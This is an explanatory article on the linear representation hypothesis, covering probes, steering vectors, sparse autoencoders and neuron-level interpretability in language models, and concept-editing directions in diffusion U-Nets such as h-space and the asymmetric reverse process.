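# Linear representations in diffusion models and language models: which findings carry over and which depend on the architecture

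## The linear representation hypothesis and how diffusion models work

The linear representation hypothesis is that a neural network encodes a concept as a direction in its activations. An activation is the vector, often several thousand numbers long, that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. If the hypothesis holds for smiling in a network that generates faces, the activations for the same face with and without a smile differ by roughly the same vector, whoever the person is. Anyone who has that vector can use simple arithmetic to read the concept from an activation or change it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, often assume some form of this hypothesis.

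Most tests of the hypothesis have used language models, which learn to predict the next word. Diffusion models learn a different task from different data. They generate images, and recently text, by removing noise over many steps. Regularities that appear in both kinds of model are unlikely to be by-products of word prediction. When a regularity appears in only one kind, the training task or the architecture probably contributes to it.

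### What the hypothesis claims

The intuition goes back to word embeddings, vectors that stand for words, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the formulation that most later work repeats. They call a representation linear if features, loosely the properties of an input, correspond to directions in activation space. When several features are present with strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the activation is

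$$a = s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. A network may need a very nonlinear computation to work out how broadly a face smiles. The definition requires only that the result enter the activation as a multiple of a fixed vector.

A space with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 mutually orthogonal directions, but far more that are almost orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more features than dimensions along such directions, and they demonstrated it in very small networks, for instance with 20 features and 5 dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the five most important. When the features were active less often, it represented more of them, along overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, one active feature also produces small readings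 for several others, and the network needs a nonlinearity to remove them. Storing features linearly (linear representation) therefore does not guarantee that a linear method can retrieve them (linear accessibility). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng treat these as separate claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, classical results show that on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ neurons are enough, provided that the decoder may be nonlinear.

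The 2022 definition also combined two ideas that Chris Olah, one of its authors, later separated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features are mathematically linear, meaning that they combine by addition and that a feature grows more intense as its vector grows longer. Olah considers mathematical linearity more fundamental. A feature could occupy a plane, for example with the days of the week spread around it, and most interpretability methods would need only small changes. But the field would have to rethink its basic tools if addition and scaling failed.

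Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features that a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak version well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many directions is not evidence that a network uses nothing else. In Smith's example, a chess network might use a patchwork of circuits and heuristics to follow the rule for how a knight moves, without any direction that represents the rule.

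"Direction" itself has had several meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, list three:

- Subspace: pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, all differ along one shared line.
- Measurement: a linear function of the activation gives the (log-odds) probability that the concept is present.
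- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved how these are connected at the output of a language model. Such a model turns a context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, holds a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, and assigns probabilities by $P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$. From this it follows that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

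If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, one vector is enough to measure the concept in any context, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. The intervention sense needs a second vector, in the space of contexts. Adding it to $\lambda(x)$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but does not change the odds between, say, "king" and its French equivalent "roi". The two vectors generally differ, but Park and colleagues show that they coincide under a particular inner product, in which any two concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal.

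The choice of inner product matters because training does not determine it. If we multiply every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix and every $\lambda(x)$ by the inverse transpose of that matrix, all the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between concept directions can change. A report that two concepts are orthogonal therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

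The theorems rely on word pairs and hold only for the last layer, just before the model picks a word. Nguyen and Leng (2025) object in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that word pairs don't suit every concept, since no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue, and that they can be ambiguous, since king and queen are also neighbouring playing cards. An image diffusion model has no vocabulary and no such layer, so the theorems give no reason to expect directions in its representations. Support for directions in image models has to come from experiments or a different argument.

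### Testing the claim: probes and steering

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They argue that most of this literature relies on the weak version, that some features are directions. No result could refute this version, because a defender can always reply that a feature that isn't a direction was not one of the "some". They read the strong version as a claim about all features, so a single nonlinear feature refutes it. Researchers have found several, though Smith's looser "nearly all" could survive a few exceptions. The open question is therefore which features are linear, and where.

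Lee and colleagues want every claim about linearity to name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. Changing any one of these can reverse the conclusion. For example, in a network that plays the board game Othello, the representation looks poorly linear if the feature is "black or white piece" but almost perfectly linear if it is "my piece or yours". One set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

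Their definition has two parts. Fix a model, a location $l$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a labelling $y_f(x)$ that gives the correct value of the feature $f$ for each input. Choose a loss $\ell_f$ that scores errors, and a tolerance $\tau$. With $a_l(x)$ for the activation, the feature has a linear representation at $l$ if there exist a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_f\big(W a_l(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \le \tau.$$

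This means that some linear readout of the activation predicts the feature with an average loss of at most $\tau$ over these inputs. For example, if the feature is "wears glasses", the loss counts mistakes and $\tau$ is 0.05, then some linear classifier labels at least 95% of the images correctly. Lee and colleagues call this representation formation. Representation use is the further claim that the rest of the network depends on the information the readout extracts. Researchers test this by altering the activation and checking whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

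Researchers test whether a representation has formed by fitting a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, to activations with known labels. They keep the probe linear because a more powerful one might learn the task itself and score well regardless of what the activations represent. A high score from a linear probe shows only that the information is available. If the score is low, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

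For use, the standard tool is steering, in which the researcher changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights as they are. Usually this means adding a fixed vector:

$$a_l(x) \;\to\; a_l(x) + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the concept direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The most common recipe for $v$, according to Nguyen and Leng, takes the difference between activations for contrasting inputs, such as truthful and untruthful statements. Others use the weights of a probe, the main axes of variation in the activations, or a vector that gradient descent finds by optimising the output directly.

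A direction that detects a feature accurately may still work poorly for steering. Nguyen and Leng cite an experiment on truthfulness in which steering with vectors from probes did much worse than steering with activation differences. Park and colleagues suggest one mechanism. If French text in the data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness, and its weights would then mix the two. Steering with a large $\alpha$ can also mislead, because it pushes activations outside the range that real inputs produce, where the network's behavior may reveal little about how it normally works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering often works even when the ideal geometric conditions are only partly met. One such condition is that the directions of different features are orthogonal, so that changing one leaves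 the others untouched.

### How a diffusion model generates an image

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that most later work builds on. A fixed procedure adds a little Gaussian noise to an image at each of $T$ steps, until only noise is left. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, one formula jumps straight to any step $t$:

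$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. In training, the computer draws an image, a random step and some random noise, mixes them by this formula, and asks a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to recover the noise. The loss is the squared error:

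$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t, x_0, \epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\big].$$

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, since solving the noising formula for $x_0$ gives an estimate

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, so a network trained with squared error ideally computes the posterior mean, which is the average of those images weighted by how likely each is given $x_t$. This average is a blur of many possible images at high noise and gets close to a single image as the noise decreases. The network's noise prediction, multiplied by a factor, also estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images and points toward more likely ones. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion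 Guidance* (2026) writes this as $\nabla_{x_t} \log q(x_t) \approx -\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)/\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$.

Generation starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats a small correction:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z.$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal's variance kept in the single step $t$, so $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$. The term $\sigma_t z$ is fresh noise, which the last step omits. Generating one image takes from a few to a thousand passes through the same network. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the broad structure as forming first and the details later. A concept such as pose may therefore matter at different steps from one such as skin texture.

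The fresh noise is a nuisance for experiments, because two runs differ even when nobody has touched the model. Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM) remove it. They keep the training loss, and so work with a network trained in the usual way, but in their deterministic form they take the step

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t),$$

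which re-noises the current estimate of the clean image to a slightly lower level with the noise that the network has just predicted. The starting noise now fixes the final image. A researcher can generate a face, generate it again from the same noise with a vector added to the activations, and put every difference down to the vector. Run backwards, the procedure gives inversion, which takes an existing photograph to a starting noise that will reproduce it, approximately in practice. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) uses inversion of this sort, with guidance switched off. It is also what lets people edit real photographs as well as generated pictures.

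Text enters as a further input. A separate network turns the prompt into vectors, and the denoiser becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, with $c$ for the prompt. On its own this follows prompts rather loosely, so most systems add classifier-free guidance. They run the denoiser with the prompt and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big), \qquad w > 1.$$

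Classifier-free guidance is already a kind of linear arithmetic with concepts, though it acts on the network's outputs, not its activations. It also complicates steering, since the experimenter must decide whether to add the steering vector in the pass with the prompt, the pass without it, or both.

Many newer image models use flow matching, which mixes image and noise as $x_t = (1 - t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ for $t$ between 0 and 1 and trains the network to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) points out that dividing $x_t$ by $1 - t$ turns this into ordinary diffusion with noise of size $t/(1 - t)$. The different formula alone is therefore no reason to expect findings about one kind of model to fail in the other, though a difference in architecture might be.

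### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The formulas do not specify what kind of network $\epsilon_\theta$ is. For several years it was nearly always a U-Net, which is a type of convolutional network. Convolutional networks slide small filters over a grid of numbers. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the grid in stages while increasing the number of values in each cell, called channels. The second half enlarges the grid to full size. Skip connections pass the grids from the first half directly to the matching stages of the second. In models that take text, cross-attention layers let each cell use the vectors that represent the prompt.

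Researchers can read activations after any of these stages, but the narrow middle is the obvious place because its grid has the fewest cells and each cell summarises a large part of the image. Later work calls the middle's activations over all denoising steps h-space. Adding a vector to these activations can change the content of the picture while the skip connections carry fine detail around the middle.

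The design of a diffusion transformer doesn't single out one layer as the obvious place to look for concepts. The model cuts the noisy image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and sends these vectors through a stack of blocks of equal width. In each block, attention moves information between patches, then a small network processes each patch separately, and both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. Each block typically uses the step number to rescale its activations. The prompt enters through cross-attention, or as extra vectors that pass through the stack alongside the patches. At the end, a linear layer turns each patch vector back into a piece of the image. Activations can be read for every patch after every block, and also inside individual attention heads. This layout is close to that of a language model, with patches in place of words.

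Both architectures often work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end. In both, the location in Lee and colleagues' definition has to include the denoising step as well as the layer, because the same layer produces a new activation at each step, from an input with a different amount of noise.

### The assumptions behind the linear picture

A researcher who finds a vector $v$ on some examples and adds $\alpha v$ to edit others relies on more than the weak hypothesis. Several assumptions come along with it or with the tools built around it, and each can fail while the others hold:

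1. One direction per concept. A single vector captures the concept, which needs neither a plane nor a curve.
2. The same direction for every input. A vector for "smiling" that comes from one set of faces also works on a face outside that set.
3. Effects proportional to the size of the step. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the change in the output, and reversing its sign reverses the change.
4. Effects that add. Adding the vectors for "smiling" and "older" together gives an older, smiling face, and neither edit disturbs the other.
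5. Stability over denoising steps. A direction found at one noise level still carries the same concept at another. A language model that writes from left to right has no exact counterpart to this; the closest is stability across positions in the text.
6. Sparse dictionaries. Each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed stock, so that a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns such a stock from examples, can recover them.
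7. Localization. The concept sits in identifiable layers, attention heads or patches, and changing the activations there is enough to change the concept.
8. Agreement between models. Networks that different people train separately arrive at the same directions, up to a rotation or some other simple linear map.

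## What had been found in language models, 2013 to 2026

Most of these assumptions come from work on language models. The oldest evidence for them is the arithmetic of word embeddings that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013, in which king minus man plus woman gives a vector close to queen. The same arithmetic solves other analogies. For example, Paris minus France plus Spain gives a vector close to Madrid.

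The method was less general than the famous examples suggest. Lee and colleagues cite a drop in accuracy for GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, from 75% on an early analogy test to under 30% on BATS, a larger test from 2016. Some relations gave a constant difference and others did not, and researchers argued for years about why.

### Relations that are common in the training data

One answer is that linearity depends on how often the words appear together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this on modern language models with 24 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. Their notion of linearity is looser than a constant difference. If $s$ is the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation, from which the model produces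 the object ("trumpet"), they ask whether one matrix and one vector per relation give

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

Word-vector arithmetic is the special case in which $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged and $b$ is the constant difference. To find $W$, the researchers computed how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$ (the Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives) and averaged it over eight examples. They then tested whether the fitted map worked for other subjects. They also used the map to edit activations, for example changing the one for Miles Davis to make the model answer "guitar", and counted how often such edits succeeded.

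To measure frequency, the researchers searched the OLMo models' roughly two trillion tokens of training text for about 10,000 names and terms, and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same passage. The success of the edits correlated strongly with these counts (r = 0.82), more than with the frequency of the subject or the object alone. A relation was almost always close to linear once its subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether the model reached that count early or late in training made no difference.

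The result is a correlation in three models, since Merullo and colleagues didn't train new models with altered frequencies. But the link was regular enough that a regression fitted on one model could estimate how often objects appeared in another model's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only the model's probabilities for the correct answers.

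In one exception, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits through the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model could evidently retrieve the fact in a way that a single linear map doesn't capture, so good performance on a concept doesn't guarantee that its representation is linear.

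### The Othello model

It is easier to say in advance which features a model ought to represent for a board game than for natural language, because the state of the board is known exactly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on sequences of legal moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The model received only the names of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Because later moves can flip a disc, the list of moves does not directly give the colour of a square.

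Li and colleagues trained probes to label every square black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

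| Probe | First layer tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for black and white had learned almost nothing at the first layer. The same kind of probe reached only about 35% when trained on a transformer with random weights.

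The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered moves. To recover colour, a probe must therefore compute whether the two facts agree. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a linear one can't, even if each fact has its own direction. The relative labels also suit the task better, because the legality of a move depends on who owns the discs, not on their colour.

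Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. In each of 1,000 positions, they chose a disc to flip and added the corresponding probe direction to the activations at several layers. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the wrong and missing ones. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 that Li and colleagues achieved with a more elaborate method, which optimised the activations through a nonlinear probe. Editing too few layers did not work, possibly because the residual stream still carries information that earlier layers wrote there.

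*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on an Othello model with a single layer. The board representation explains only part of the model's play. Late in the game, the eight-layer model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts are enough when few squares remain empty, though edits to the board representation still changed the predictions.

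Nanda and colleagues compare the choice of labels to a case from physics. If a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects, it represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and nothing in the network makes one description better than the other. The risk is that a researcher can defend almost any claim of linearity by redefining the feature after every failed probe. The Othello result is convincing mainly because steering with the new directions also worked.

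### Steering, and where it works best

Researchers have steered ordinary language models in the same way, though they could score the results less exactly. Lee and colleagues list experiments that shifted text from negative to positive sentiment, made it less toxic or changed its political slant. One of the broader studies, by Agarwal, Navani and Barez in 2025, covered six behaviours: hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. They compared probing and steering across layers and found that, in a 28-layer model, both worked best at the 15th.

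In other studies, steering for sentiment and toxicity was also most effective in the middle layers and weakened toward the end of the network. Linear probes for the latitude and longitude of places, or for the release dates of books, improved with depth until about halfway through and then leveled off.

This is a problem for theory, because the proofs by Park and colleagues concern the last layer. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) argues, also for the last layer, that next-word prediction makes representations approximately linear in the log probabilities of underlying concepts. Yet Lee and colleagues found that the nonlinear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer. They regard the mismatch as an open problem. All the blocks of a language model have the same width, so a narrow middle can't be the explanation. In a U-Net, the middle is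 also the narrowest part, so when an experiment finds good directions there, it is hard to separate the effect of depth from that of width.

### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require a researcher to name the concept first, and that step went wrong with Othello. Individual neurons seemed to offer a way around this, since a researcher could look at the inputs that activate each one and see what they have in common. But many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

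Superposition became the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, because features stored along overlapping directions can share neurons. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when the features are fully orthogonal but don't line up with the neurons.

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to recover the hidden directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this without labels. It turns an activation $a$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

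$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A common training loss is

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each column of $W_d$ is then a candidate concept direction, and $f_i$ is its strength. The autoencoder will return a stock of such directions whether or not the network builds its activations from them, so the directions need separate tests.

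Early applications to language models in 2023 used small ones. In Pythia-70M, researchers found a direction for words beginning with "w". In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the tests of the most famous of these, the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge's name, to indirect descriptions and photographs of the bridge, and to text about it in several languages. It also responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, but reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

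Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model would ordinarily answer that it has none, but now it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". It also steered other conversations back to the bridge. The experiment shows that the direction has a strong and specific effect on the output. As with any very strong steering, it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

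### The return to individual neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the reasoning that had led the field from neurons to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata had helped find the image-model circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of dog neurons.

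The essay also reports a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of what looks like a mixture to gradual growth from one concept into its neighbours. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one function.

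A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

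It is less clear how far the sparsity result generalises. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the research group inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve many more neurons in a larger model.

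In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied polysemanticity in neurons' outputs. Each neuron in a transformer block adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read this vector with the J-lens, which links intermediate activations to words by averaging many Jacobians into one linear map per layer. The tool comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

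A neuron can look polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not when judged by its output. In Shone and Dunlap's example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" both times. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Individual facts usually depended on many neurons, but mostly on ones for related concepts.

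These findings would be consistent with the weak linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues' definition requires a strength multiplied by a fixed vector, and here the vectors are already part of the network. Finding them would therefore no longer require training a separate dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods, although neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

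Even if each neuron had a single clear meaning, some superposition would remain in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each block but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap. Interference between concepts would still affect probes and steering vectors that act on the residual stream.

Cammarata found that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early convolutional image classifier, were easy to interpret. In a version with the same model size and training data but architectural improvements like those in later networks, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons to be interpretable. This suggests that a convolutional network's architecture can cause polysemantic neurons, so finding them in an old U-Net would not imply that a diffusion transformer has them too.

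## Editing directions and linear probes in U-Nets, 2022 to 2023

Images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, were already easy to edit with vector arithmetic. A GAN turns a single vector, often of 512 numbers, into an image in one pass. This vector determines almost everything in the image, and researchers found directions in the vector space that changed the age, pose or smile of any generated face. Real photographs were harder to edit because it is often difficult to find a vector that reproduces them.

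Diffusion models had the opposite problem. DDIM inversion recovers a starting noise that reproduces a photograph almost exactly, but nobody knew of useful directions in the noise. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) describes the space of starting noise as only partly smooth. As the noise changes, the image stays similar at first but soon changes abruptly into something quite different. Optimising the noise to match a text description tended to distort the image or change the wrong thing. People therefore edited images by mixing in a reference picture, following the gradients of a separate classifier, or retraining the whole network for each attribute.

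In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) looked for directions in the activations instead. They left the weights of several U-Nets unchanged and added vectors at the narrow middle layer. The edits made faces smile or look younger, made dogs look happy, and turned churches into department stores.

### Why a shift in the predicted noise cancels out

A simpler idea would be to add a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to the noise that the network predicts at each step. Kwon and colleagues showed why this has little effect. A deterministic DDIM step uses the prediction twice, first to estimate the clean image and then to add noise back to that estimate. If the predicted noise is larger, the step subtracts more noise and then adds more back. The net change is

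$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon .$$

A single step adds very little noise, so $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the two terms are almost equal in size. For example, when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\alpha_t = 0.999$, the estimate of the clean image contributes $-0.7075\,\Delta\epsilon$ and the added noise contributes $+0.7068\,\Delta\epsilon$, which leaves only $-0.0007\,\Delta\epsilon$.

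Their solution, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), uses the shifted prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ for the clean image and the original prediction $\epsilon$ for the noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0(\tilde\epsilon) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon .$$

The shift now persists through the step, but the procedure needs both predictions, so every edited step requires a second pass through the network.

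The proof covers only one step, and small changes in the same direction can add up over many steps. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) used the shifted prediction in both places and could still edit images. The effects were weaker than with the asymmetric process, but a larger shift produced very similar images. The asymmetric process therefore amplifies edits, but the directions don't depend on it.

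### Adding the shift at the middle layer

Even with the asymmetric process, when Kwon and colleagues optimised a shift of the predicted noise on one face, it changed that face only slightly and distorted others. They instead added a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the middle layer's activations $h_t$ at each step, and the second half of the U-Net turned the result into a noise prediction. In their models for 256-by-256-pixel images, the middle layer is an 8-by-8 grid with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers per step. These activations, over all steps, make up h-space.

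To find $\Delta h_t$ they used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space. Let $\Delta T$ be the difference between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and $\Delta I$ the difference between its vectors for the edited and original estimates of the clean image. The loss is

$$L = \lambda_1\big(1 - \cos(\Delta I, \Delta T)\big) + \lambda_2\,\big|\hat x_0^{\text{edit}} - \hat x_0^{\text{original}}\big| .$$

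The first term rewards changing the picture in the direction of the text, and the second penalises other changes. The method thus starts from a concept direction in CLIP and searches for a counterpart in the diffusion model.

Kwon and colleagues chose the middle layer because it has the smallest grid and no skip connection feeds into it directly. They also trained the same edit at the other layers and compared the results using example pictures from the training images. Edits at the first six layers barely changed the picture. Edits just before and after the middle layer worked but needed careful tuning, and edits at later layers produced severe artefacts. *CASL* (2026), which describes a method for interpreting diffusion models with sparse autoencoders, still relies on this comparison when it calls the middle layer's information the "richest and most disentangled". The pictures support only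 the narrower conclusion that the middle layer was the easiest to edit with this method.

The layers that most influence the image may differ between U-Nets. Schaerf generated two images in parallel and copied one layer's activations from the first into the second at every step. No single layer determined the whole image. The most influential layers were in the middle and early second half of Stable Diffusion XL, late in the first half of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and in the second half of Kandinsky.

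### The evidence for each claim

Kwon and colleagues claimed that the same shift has the same effect on different images, that scaling it controls the strength of the change, that adding shifts for different attributes combines their effects, and that a shift stays roughly the same across denoising steps. Support for these claims is uneven, partly because the team produced shifts in two ways.

To test whether an edit could be reused, they optimised vectors, one for each step, until the face in one image smiled. They then added the same vectors while generating other faces, and those faces smiled too. This is direct evidence for a shared concept direction, but it covers only one concept. No other experiment in the main text reuses a shift optimised on one image.

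In the other experiments, the shift came from a small network $f_t$, trained on 1,000 images for each attribute:

$$\Delta h_t = f_t(h_t).$$

Kwon and colleagues preferred the network $f_t$ because it trained faster and was less sensitive to the learning rate. But $f_t$ computes the shift from the current activation, so it could produce a different vector for every face, and a successful edit with it doesn't show that one direction is enough.

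They tested how much it mattered that the shift could vary between images by averaging the network's shifts over 20 images and using the average in place of the individual shifts. The edited pictures were almost identical for attributes that occur in the training data, such as youth, so a fixed vector seems to account for most of the edit in those cases. The average was less reliable for styles absent from the training data, such as Pixar characters.

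Kwon and colleagues also multiplied the output of $f_t$ by different factors. The expression changed gradually as the factor increased, and negative factors changed it the other way, although $f_t$ had been trained only for the positive direction. They judged this from series of pictures and did not measure whether the change was proportional to the factor.

Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal", in pairs and all together, produced faces with the combined attributes. These results are also examples, with no measurement of how much each edit disturbed the others.

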